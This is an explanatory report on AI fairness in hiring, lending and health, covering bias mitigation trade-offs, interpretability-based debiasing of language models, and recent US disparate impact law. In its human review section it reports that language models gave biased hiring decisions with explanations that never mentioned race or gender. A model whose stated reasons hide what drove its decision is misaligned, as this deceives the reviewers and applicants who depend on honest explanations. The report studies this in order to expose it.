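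*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat specialised fairness methods. The paper covers image models and models that handle both images and text. Training on randomly altered images, a technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

Group thresholds can also widen the gap in selection rates between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested software that sets group thresholds to equalise these rates, using data on subjects such as lending, health and education. The software narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap began above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it began below 5. A developer with a small gap may therefore do better not to adjust thresholds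 by group.

Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. One test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so changing a single decision could greatly alter either group's selection rate. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the software narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

In the remaining failure, an improvement disappeared on new data. The model predicted students' results and had practically memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records didn't suit new students. The gap between male and female students grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap on new students fell to 0.7 points. A related problem occurred in Amsterdam, where a welfare model showed new disparities in a pilot after the city had reweighed the training data.

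The loss of accuracy in these tests varied greatly. On law school data, three types of model reduced the gap by 96% to 97%, but one lost 15.9 points of accuracy, another 14.8 and the third only 1.0. These figures overstate how much accuracy was lost by reducing the gap, because the software also switched from maximising overall accuracy to giving equal weight to accuracy on positive and negative cases. The size of the overstatement is unknown because Narla didn't measure the effect of that switch separately.

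### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose the system identifies 80% of white patients who will develop cancer, but only 60% of Black patients who will. Lowering the threshold for Black patients raises their figure to 70%, but lowering it further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can handle. The developer could close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until their figure also falls to 70%. The system would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

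This can happen because groups can have equal results whether those results are good or bad. A lender that approves nobody has equal selection rates. Developers usually look for the most accurate model among those that treat groups equally, and changing uncertain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that each closed gaps partly by worsening results for the better-off group. A report that gives only the size of the gap wouldn't show that loss.

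Narrowing the gap between groups can even make every group worse off. In one of Narla's tests, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The adjustment brought that ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% actually defaulted. Some of that increase may again come from the switch in what the software maximised.

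Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta adopted a system to reduce differences between groups in who sees certain ads. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the system reduced the measured differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement didn't require Meta to maintain the total number of views these ads received.

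One reply is that losses to one group often accompany gains for another. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 32 tasks, each with a single protected attribute, using tabular data about people. Reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's average selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the other group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. In earlier studies of image models, by contrast, fairness methods tended to worsen results for everyone. But *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes several of the datasets used in *Software Fairness Dilemma* as unsuitable for comparing such methods, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

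Some losses are unavoidable when places are limited. If the hiring company can shortlist only 1,320 people, it can't select more from B without selecting fewer from A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from those that a fairness method adds unnecessarily. Cancer warnings are different, because a hospital can warn one patient and still warn another, unless follow-up appointments are scarce.

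Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum of 70%, the cancer system could keep identifying 80% of white patients once it identified 70% of Black patients. *OxonFair* (2024) describes software that can impose such a minimum or prevent changes that level down. One objection is that a minimum lets the remaining gap persist.

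A developer can answer that objection by combining the two requirements. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equality while also setting a minimum for each group's results. If the minimum for white patients is 80%, the developer can achieve equality only by identifying more Black patients, perhaps with a better test. This minimum is needed even when the aim is to help the worst off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that fairness measures with that aim can still level down if they require equal results between groups.

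Chen and colleagues also tried applying the most effective of their methods only to the disadvantaged group. This kept that group's gains without reducing the other group's selection rate, and raised the overall selection rate by about one percentage point on average. The approach works only if the deployer can select more people, and it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

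The incentive argument of Hardt and colleagues is the best defence of strict equality. A lender that must refuse good applicants loses money, so it has a reason to improve its model. The argument is much weaker in medicine, where the harm would fall on patients whose cancers are missed. A developer should therefore report each group's results before and after a change, and should accept a loss to one group only if it produces a gain for another or is temporary and clearly justified.

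### Instructions and hidden names in language models

An employer that uses a language model can't easily reweigh its training data, so the simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. As mentioned earlier, these instructions stopped working in realistic prompts, which included a real company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page.

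With these details, Mistral Small's race gap in interview rates rose from about 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking these models to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. The gaps still favoured Black candidates and women after the researchers removed statements about diversity from one company's description.

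Gerszberg and colleagues had similar trouble with seven older models. They told the models to evaluate candidates fairly and uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, asked them to give reasons, or did both. None of these changes reliably reduced gender gaps, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates.

Removing names from résumés leaves other cues to race in place. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Deleting the college as well would remove information that an employer may legitimately want.

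Further training could address the problem more directly. A developer could show a model pairs of applications that differ only in a name and penalise it whenever its answers differ. But the model might learn to treat only those pairs alike, or it might overcorrect, as several models in Gao and colleagues' paired tests may have done. Evidence from a different task is not encouraging. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared methods for making fair predictions from tables of data, and conventional methods consistently beat those based on language models. Further training of the language models offered only limited gains over conventional methods, and artificially balanced test data made the language models look fairer than they were.

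### Editing a model's internal representations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. Karvonen and Marks found that they could reduce bias by changing the part of these numbers that distinguishes race or gender. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model texts about people of two groups and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction that separates the groups.
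3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. As the model reads an application, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

For one attribute, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If the midpoint is 3 and a name puts the activation at 4, the edit moves it back by 1. A name associated with the other group might put it at 2, and the edit would move it forward by 1. The model then has the same value for both along that direction.

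This was the only method in the study that kept working with realistic prompts. Across four models, it usually reduced gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The researchers found the directions using invented texts, yet the edit worked on real résumés and also reduced the bias linked to colleges. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

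The edit lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In prompts where the models had shown no bias, it changed average acceptance rates by no more than 1.8 points.

This method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer using a closed model over the internet has to rely on the developer to apply it. The experiment compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. Like a paired test, editing does nothing about a rule such as the one against career gaps, which harms women through a real difference between their records and men's.

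### Human review

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes, but that person often lacks the information to do so. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons models gave for biased decisions and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cue changed, and again found none. A recruiter reading the explanations would have seen only ordinary arguments about experience or skills.

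Reviewers may also see only the people the system has already approved. The hiring screen rejected 3,680 applicants, of whom 704 were qualified, and a recruiter who checks only the shortlist won't find any of those 704. Reading all the rejected applications at five minutes each would take about 307 hours, which would cancel much of the benefit of using software. A practical compromise is to review applications just below the threshold, along with a random sample of the other rejections to find qualified applicants who scored far below it.

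More review doesn't guarantee a smaller disparity. In the hospital programme described earlier, doctors' choices barely changed the share of Black patients. Review can also widen the disparity. If recruiters interview 450 of the 900 people shortlisted from A and 168 of the 420 from B, the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The deployer should measure selection rates before and after review, and run paired tests on the whole process, including the reviewers.

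Review is most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks and the authority to overrule it. For instance, a loan officer could ask an applicant with a short credit history for rent receipts. Someone who sees only the score and the model's explanation has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

### Changing the task or not using the system

Sometimes it is better to change what the system does. For example, the language model accepted 450 men and 300 women under the employer's rule against career gaps. If the applicants the rule excluded are just as likely to be suitable, the employer can drop the rule and fill the same 750 places with 375 men and 375 women, without knowing anyone's sex or setting separate thresholds.

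An employer can also give a language model a narrower task. Instead of asking for an overall judgement of each applicant, it can ask the model to find the required licence and years of experience, then apply a fixed rule to those facts. Names and dialect influence the model less when the question has a checkable answer. The employer still has to test whether the model overlooks facts more often in some groups' applications, and whether the fixed rule itself has a disparate impact.

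Another option is to use the system only to offer something extra. A hospital could use the system's predictions to invite more patients for an assessment, while still accepting referrals from doctors. Patients whom the model misses would keep their existing route to care, although sharing invitations unequally between groups would still be a disparity.

Not deploying a system makes sense when serious harm remains after these changes, or when the developer can't measure the harm well enough to know. Amazon reached that point with its résumé tool. The decision can also apply to only some uses. The pymetrics models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of positions, so an employer could withhold a model from those positions and use it for others.

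A system should be compared with whatever would replace it. An employer that abandons a screening model may go back to recruiters, and the field experiments with fictitious applications found that employers favoured white names too. If the old process is worse, dropping the model could increase the harm. If nobody has measured the old process, the employer should test it the same way before assuming either choice is safer.

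## Whether reducing disparate impact is itself discrimination

A developer that narrows a gap between groups usually changes who gets chosen. The alternative hiring screen described earlier shortlists 32 more qualified people from group B than the original does, and 32 fewer from group A. If the developer picked that screen because of those numbers, the people from group A who were left off the shortlist can ask whether they lost their places because of their race or sex.

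The US government has taken their side. It makes its case most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In response to a question from Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, the Office concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the agency interprets and applies them.

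### The objection

The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal results.
2. Nearly every job requirement or hiring process puts some protected group at a disadvantage.
3. If a gap exposes an employer to liability, and justifying it is expensive and uncertain, the employer's safest course is to watch the racial or sex balance of its decisions and adjust them.
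4. An employer that changes a rule in order to alter that balance discriminates against the people who lose by the change, even if the new rule never mentions race or sex.
5. The government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it could not lawfully practise itself.
6. So the law may punish a disparity only when the circumstances suggest that the employer probably intended it.

The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide which firefighters to promote. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Candidates who had done well then sued the city for discrimination and won. The Office describes New Haven's position as impossible, since the city risked a suit whether it kept the results or discarded them. Justice Scalia wrote in a separate opinion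 that disparate impact doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales".

The objection also has a moral version that doesn't depend on the Constitution. A firefighter who studied for months and passed a fair exam has a complaint if the city discards his result because too many people of his race passed.

To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office would narrow each step of the three-step test:

1. The complainant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
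2. The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
3. The complainant's alternative must be equally effective, taking account of its cost and other burdens. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails.

The Office rejects the view, once held by some academics and by the US Commission on Civil Rights, that only minorities and women can bring disparate impact claims. On its reading, a man could challenge a neutral test that excludes too many men. But it argues that protecting everyone doesn't solve the problem, because an employer could still feel pressure to balance its numbers across groups.

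### How much pressure employers feel

The claim that nearly every hiring process produces a gap is true of small gaps but doubtful for gaps large enough to support a lawsuit. The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of positions, which is far from nearly all, though cruder screens may do worse.

Employers do face pressure to even out their selection rates. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 rules that contain the four-fifths rule, an employer whose hiring process has an adverse impact is expected to validate it, usually by commissioning a study of how the process relates to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. An employer that can't afford this may find it easier to even out its selection rates. Research described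 earlier found that vendors of hiring software consider the four-fifths rule when they build their products.

But the Office offers no survey of how employers respond. It reasons from incentives and the example of New Haven. Evidence from elsewhere suggests a milder response than quotas. Some of the US lenders whom Black and colleagues interviewed refused to give up any accuracy to reduce a disparity, even after decades of government supervision. Madison also kept its strength test for firefighters and won in court.

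Title VII also forbids the crudest ways of reducing disparate impact. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Nor does it require anyone to prefer a group in order to correct a statistical imbalance. An employer that adopts a quota to avoid a disparate impact claim therefore risks a claim of intentional discrimination.

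Fourteen state attorneys general, including that of Massachusetts, replied to the federal government in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance stresses that the law prohibits only unjustified disparities, such as those that persist when less harmful options are available. An employer whose requirement produces a disparity can justify the requirement or choose a better one, and neither response requires a quota. But the attorneys general go too far when they write that civil rights laws "do not pit some people against others", because when places are limited, a rule change that helps one applicant will often mean that another loses a place.

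### Two readings of *Ricci*

In *Ricci*, minority candidates had passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, and the Supreme Court agreed that this was enough to begin a disparate impact case. But it held that the city could discard the exam results only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a case. The city had no such basis, because the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that an equally valid alternative was available.

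The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact doctrine pushes employers to discriminate even when they have done nothing wrong. Its example is New Haven, which discarded a lawful exam because it feared a suit, even though it probably would not have been liable.

Defenders of the doctrine can point out that the Court left it in place and told employers when they may act on it. It also said that an employer designing a test may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven's mistake was to act after candidates had studied for and taken the exam. A developer who compares models before release is closer to an employer designing a test, while one who replaces a model after seeing which applicants it selected is closer to New Haven. This is a good legal reason to look for disparities early.

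Neither reading settles the constitutional question, because the Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII alone. It expressly left open whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution.

The Office also claims that a neutral rule is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about electoral districts, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. A dissent isn't law, and the refusal left in place an appeals court ruling in favour of the policy. The claim may become law, but it is not yet settled.

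It also treats two purposes as one. If the employer in the earlier example drops its rule against career gaps after comparing men with women, 75 men lose places. But they had those places because the rule excluded equally suitable women, so they lose an advantage they had no job-related claim to. The New Haven firefighters, by contrast, had passed an exam that was related to the job. Both employers compared results between groups, but the moral difference is whether the rule they changed was a good test of ability.

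### What "business necessity" requires

The Office's reading of business necessity would narrow the law the most. It presumes that common requirements, including background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diplomas, are job related. Only an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job would fail.

This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which Duke Power lost because of a diploma requirement and two aptitude tests. The Office attributes the result to the company's history of segregation and the timing of its tests, which it says suggested a serious risk that the company intended to discriminate, despite the lower courts' findings. The Office even reads intent into the fable Chief Justice Burger mentioned, in which an animal is offered milk in a dish it can't drink from, arguing that whoever offered the milk knew and wanted that result.

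That may be a good reason to think Duke Power deserved to lose, but the Court gave a different one. Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

The Office bases its reading of "necessity" on an 1819 decision in which the court observed that "necessary" often means no more than convenient or useful. Congress was more specific in 1991, when it stated that it was codifying business necessity as *Griggs* and other Supreme Court decisions had explained it before *Wards Cove* (1989). The Office still relies on *Wards Cove* for its rule that an alternative must be equally effective, arguing that Congress overrode only the part of the ruling on who must prove a business justification. The Office added the words "an equally effective", in brackets, to its quotation of the third step from the statute.

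AI systems would very easily pass a test of mere rationality. Suppose an employer trains a model on supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrate one group. The model predicts the ratings well, and wanting highly rated employees is a valid purpose. The employer would meet the Office's standard at the second step without checking whether the ratings were fair.

### Whether only likely intent should count

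Both sides also cite *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) in their favour. In that case, the Supreme Court held that disparate impact claims are available under the Fair Housing Act. The Office emphasises the Court's warning that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". In its view, the Constitution permits disparate impact liability only with the safeguards the Court described, such as a strict requirement to prove causation and room for defendants to explain their policies.

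Defenders reply that the Court upheld this form of liability after considering those dangers. Under a three-step test, the defendant can justify a practice, so statistics alone do not establish liability. The Court also accepted that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and said that being aware of race does not automatically invalidate such an effort. This gives some support to a developer who measures a gap and responds with a neutral change.

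The Office's best authority is *Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended the Act to cover discriminatory results, and courts had applied it broadly for decades. But the Court held that the relevant section "imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Office argues that Title VII should be read the same way. The Office's opening quotation, about a tension with "our colorblind Constitution", also comes from a voting case, with "Title VII" inserted in brackets.

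The two statutes differ in ways that weaken the comparison. *Callais* concerned drawing a district with race in mind, whereas an employer can often comply with Title VII by dropping a requirement. Title VII also sets out disparate impact separately and rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, which suggests that Congress saw two different wrongs. The Office can answer that a good business reason simply makes intent less likely, but then it is odd that the statute makes that reason a defence to one claim and rules it out for the other.

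Requiring likely intent would also leave most harms from AI systems outside the law. The maker of the hospital algorithm chose a convenient label, and nobody suggested that it wanted sick Black patients to miss out on care. The attorneys general argue that looking at effects can expose unconscious prejudice as well as disguised hostility, and it can also expose careless modelling. If only intent counted, a company that never tested its model would face less legal risk than one that tested it, found a gap and hesitated over what to do.

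### Why algorithms may make the doctrine easier to apply

Many scholars have argued that disparate impact law suits algorithms badly, because their workings are obscure. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, think this is backwards. Human judgment was the original black box, and courts developed the doctrine to judge opaque decisions by their results. They identify three properties that make algorithms easier to challenge than people:

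- Consistency: an algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, so a difference in outcomes is less likely to be the noise of a manager's mood or fatigue.
- Replicability: anyone with access can run the system again with altered inputs, which helps to test the employer's justification and any proposed alternative.
- Flatness: an algorithm is a single fixed process, so a complainant can name it as the "particular employment practice" that Title VII requires.

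Large discrimination cases have failed because the plaintiffs could not identify a common practice behind the decisions they challenged. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), women challenged a policy of leaving pay and promotion to local managers. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as one class because thousands of managers had made their decisions in different ways. If one model had made all those decisions, the women could have pointed to it as the common practice.

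Kim and Eisler overstate how predictable the systems are when they describe outputs as deterministic. The paired tests by Gao and colleagues showed that a language model can be inconsistent about equally qualified candidates. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that such models include some randomness but reply that the pattern over many applications remains stable. A stable pattern is usually enough for statistical proof. A harder problem is that employers choose their own thresholds and let recruiters overrule the system, so the practice that causes a gap may again combine software and human decisions.

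The two scholars blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information. Rejected applicants rarely know that a model was involved, or how it treated others, so the scholars want better access to data before new legal duties. Their argument doesn't answer the constitutional objection on its own, because if algorithms make disparities easier to prove, they could also increase the pressure to balance the numbers across groups. The argument does help with the causation requirement that the Office of Legal Counsel wants to strengthen, because a complainant can rerun the model to show what caused the gap.

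*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of these ideas. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed his disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. A developer may therefore be liable under employment law even though it doesn't hire the applicants.

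In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Kim and Eisler highlight the court's description of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", which the women in *Wal-Mart* had lacked. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly leaves age claims out of its opinion because age, unlike race, is not a suspect basis for decisions under the Constitution. Even if courts accepted the whole opinion, the collective claims against Workday could continue.

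### Where the objection applies to a developer's choices

Developers use protected attributes in very different ways, and the objection is much stronger against some of them than others.

| What the developer does | How it uses the attribute | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a finished model | To measure outcomes | Weak |
| Corrects a label | To find the error, if at all | Weak |
| Chooses among neutral models | To compare finished models | Disputed |
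| Constrains or reweighs training | To shape the formula that applies to everyone | Stronger, especially if base rates truly differ |
| Sets thresholds by group | To decide each person's case | Strongest |

**Testing.** Measuring a gap between groups doesn't treat anyone differently. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can be evidence of discrimination, although it complains that federal rules lead employers to study the racial effects of almost everything they do. The EEOC went further in July 2026, when it proposed ending its annual workforce reports and called them "potentially unconstitutional", according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. But it was objecting to the government's demand for the data. Lucas told NPR that an employer breaks the law when such data motivates its decisions "in whole or in part". A voluntary test doesn't motivate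 a decision until someone acts on the result.

A hospital that changes the label its model predicts from cost to illness can justify the change without referring to race. It may have noticed the error only because it compared Black and white patients, but the old label would have been just as wrong if it had disadvantaged white patients. A developer can test such a correction by asking whether they would still make it if the groups were reversed.

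The Office's statements are in tension on how to choose among neutral models. It writes that refusing an alternative with no drawback can support an inference that the employer kept the original partly because of its disparate effects. It also writes that a neutral change made to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination. A developer with two equally good models could therefore be accused of discrimination whichever it chose.

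One way to resolve this is to check whether the original model treated equally qualified people from both groups alike. If it rejected qualified applicants from B more often, a model that rejects both groups' qualified applicants at the same rate removes an unfair barrier. The hiring screen is a harder case because the original already shortlisted qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate, while the alternative favoured those from B. Unless the assessors had overlooked qualified people in B, the people from A who lost their places have a reasonable complaint, even though the two screens are equally accurate.

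A model trained with a limit on disparity still applies one formula to every applicant and doesn't need anyone's group as an input, unlike a system with a separate standard for each group. But the developer has used people's group membership to shape the formula, with the aim of changing the results.

Whether reducing disparate impact is itself discrimination depends largely on whether the constraint corrects biased labels or distorts accurate ones. A limit on the gap in true positive rates is easier to defend than a limit on the gap in selection rates, because it compares only people who were qualified for the job.

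**Separate thresholds.** The objection applies most clearly when two people with the same score get different decisions because of their group. Title VII largely settles the question for US employment by banning different cutoffs on employment-related tests. The statute makes no exception for cases where the same score means different things for the two groups, as a defender of separate thresholds could argue it does.

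The moral complaint is weaker where people don't compete, because nobody loses a place to someone with the same score. If a hospital lowers the threshold for warning Black patients about cancer because its system misses more of their cases, white patients still get the same warnings. The practice may still be unlawful in some places.

### What the federal government has changed

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review their regulations, and asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. Like any executive order, it can't repeal a statute.

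Several agencies have since changed their rules:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules under Title VI, the law on discrimination by recipients of federal funds. Title VI, unlike Title VII, contains no provision on disparate impact.
- The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026. It will now treat a policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
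- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, gave up these cases in August 2026, as Appel reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The Labor Department rescinded its affirmative action rules for federal contractors with effect from October 26, 2026. The list of deleted rules in Crowell's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* includes the contractors' version of the Uniform Guidelines.
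- OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations and cited the June opinion as the reason.

The change that matters most to lenders took effect in July 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main statute on discrimination in lending. This ended federal enforcement of disparate impact claims under the act. The act bans discrimination but doesn't mention effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact, so a borrower can still ask a court to hold that it does. But the change makes such suits harder, because the act protects lenders that rely in good faith on the Bureau's rules. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because *Inclusive Communities*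 remains binding.

In July 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which outlined best practices for screening applicants with a criminal history (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

The Uniform Guidelines have taken longer. Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, reported in July that the agency planned to publish a final rule in November that would rescind the selection standards, effective January 2027. A separate proposal would end the recordkeeping duty. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the standards. NPR's account of that day's meeting doesn't mention the vote, so TrustList's report needs confirmation,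 but the vote would fit the agency's schedule.

Rescinding the guidelines doesn't make a discriminatory test lawful. Ogletree points out that it removes the standard method employers have used to prove business necessity, but they are still liable if they can't prove it. Courts may keep using the guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of research on employment tests. An employer that throws away its validation studies could lose its best evidence.

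### What binds courts and companies

Much of the recent activity affects only how federal agencies behave:

| Text | Its effect |
|---|---|
| Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Binds employers and courts unless Congress changes it or a court holds it unconstitutional |
| *Griggs*, *Ricci* and *Inclusive Communities* | Bind all lower courts |
| The credit regulation | Guides federal enforcement and protects lenders that rely on it, but courts decide what the statute means |
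| Executive Order 14281 | Directs federal agencies |
| The June 2026 opinion | Guides the executive branch |
| The Uniform Guidelines | May persuade courts but don't bind them |
| State statutes and regulations | Bind companies that operate in the state |
| The attorneys general's guidance | Explains existing law without creating new duties |

Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule the June opinion. Courts also don't have to follow it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. The Office of Legal Counsel cites that decision against the EEOC's old guidelines, but the decision applies equally to the agency's new position. A court could still find the Office's reasoning persuasive and adopt it, and *Callais* makes that more likely than it would have been a few years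 ago.

In the meantime, private complainants can still bring Title VII cases, but they have lost the EEOC's support, and an individual can seldom afford the investigation that a federal agency can carry out. Companies face fewer federal investigations but remain liable under Title VII.

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado had gone further than any other state with a 2024 law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, but excluded the use of a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A critic would say that this exclusion permits the kind of race-conscious decision the law should forbid.

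xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. In 2026 the legislature replaced it before the duty of care took effect, and the new version concentrates on notice and disclosure. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI, but a developer there no longer faces a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before anyone is harmed.

Other states have kept or strengthened the doctrine. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. Under California's regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, an employer's efforts to test for bias are relevant to its defence. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover housing, lending and employment.

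These laws could face the same constitutional objection, because the Constitution also forbids states from discriminating by race. Until a court accepts that objection, a company that uses one hiring model across the country has to meet the strictest state's requirements or build different systems for different states. Ogletree advises multistate employers that the most demanding jurisdiction increasingly sets the practical minimum.

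## Documenting tests, choices and known disparities

California treats an employer's efforts to test for bias as relevant to its defence, but the employer has to be able to show that it ran the tests. An employer considering buying a hiring model also needs the developer's test records, to see whether the developer tested the model on applicants like the employer's. A journalist or a rejected applicant can check a claim of fairness only if the developer provides the numbers behind it.

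A record is more useful if the developer writes part of it before seeing any results. If a lender states in March that it will give up to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy to halve a disparity, it can't easily argue in June that any loss of accuracy is too much.

### Five kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | When | What it needs to contain about disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whoever assembles a dataset | When the dataset is ready for use | How many people it includes from each group, how they got their labels, and known errors and gaps |
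| Model card | The model's developer | At release | Intended uses, and results for each group and combination of groups |
| System card | An AI laboratory | At the release of a major model | Tests of the model with its safeguards, including decisions that users are likely to ask it to make |
| Impact assessment | Usually the deployer | Before first use | Who could be harmed, how badly, and what the deployer will do about it |
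| Bias audit | An independent auditor | At intervals, usually once the system is in use | Outcomes for each group, with sample sizes and missing data |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers describe each component in a standard sheet. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which would report a model's results separately for each group and for combinations such as race and sex.

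The hospital algorithm described earlier shows why a developer needs both a model card and a datasheet. A model card could have included the correct finding that the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But only a good datasheet would have given a hospital reason to doubt that the software could identify the sickest patients, by showing that the costs in the records reflected access to care as well as illness.

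A system card covers the model and the laboratory's safeguards and instructions, because these also affect the answers. But an employer that adds its own instructions and threshold has built a different system, which the laboratory has not tested.

An impact assessment covers consequences that accuracy tests cannot measure. If a welfare agency plans to use a model to flag claims, the assessment should say whether payments stop during an investigation and how quickly an honest claimant can get them back. Katyal's 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that companies voluntarily write "human impact statements", because legislators seemed unwilling to act and trade secrecy kept outsiders from examining the software. Colorado later planned to require impact assessments but dropped the idea in 2026.

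### An entry for the hiring screen

A developer could document the invented hiring screen from earlier sections like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Shortlisting for one job, at the threshold used in the test |
| Groups | A and B, men and women, and the four combinations, from answers on the application form. Age and disability not tested |
| Main measure, chosen in advance | True positive rate, because the worst mistake is to reject a qualified applicant |
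| Second measure | Adverse impact ratio, because US employment law starts from selection rates |
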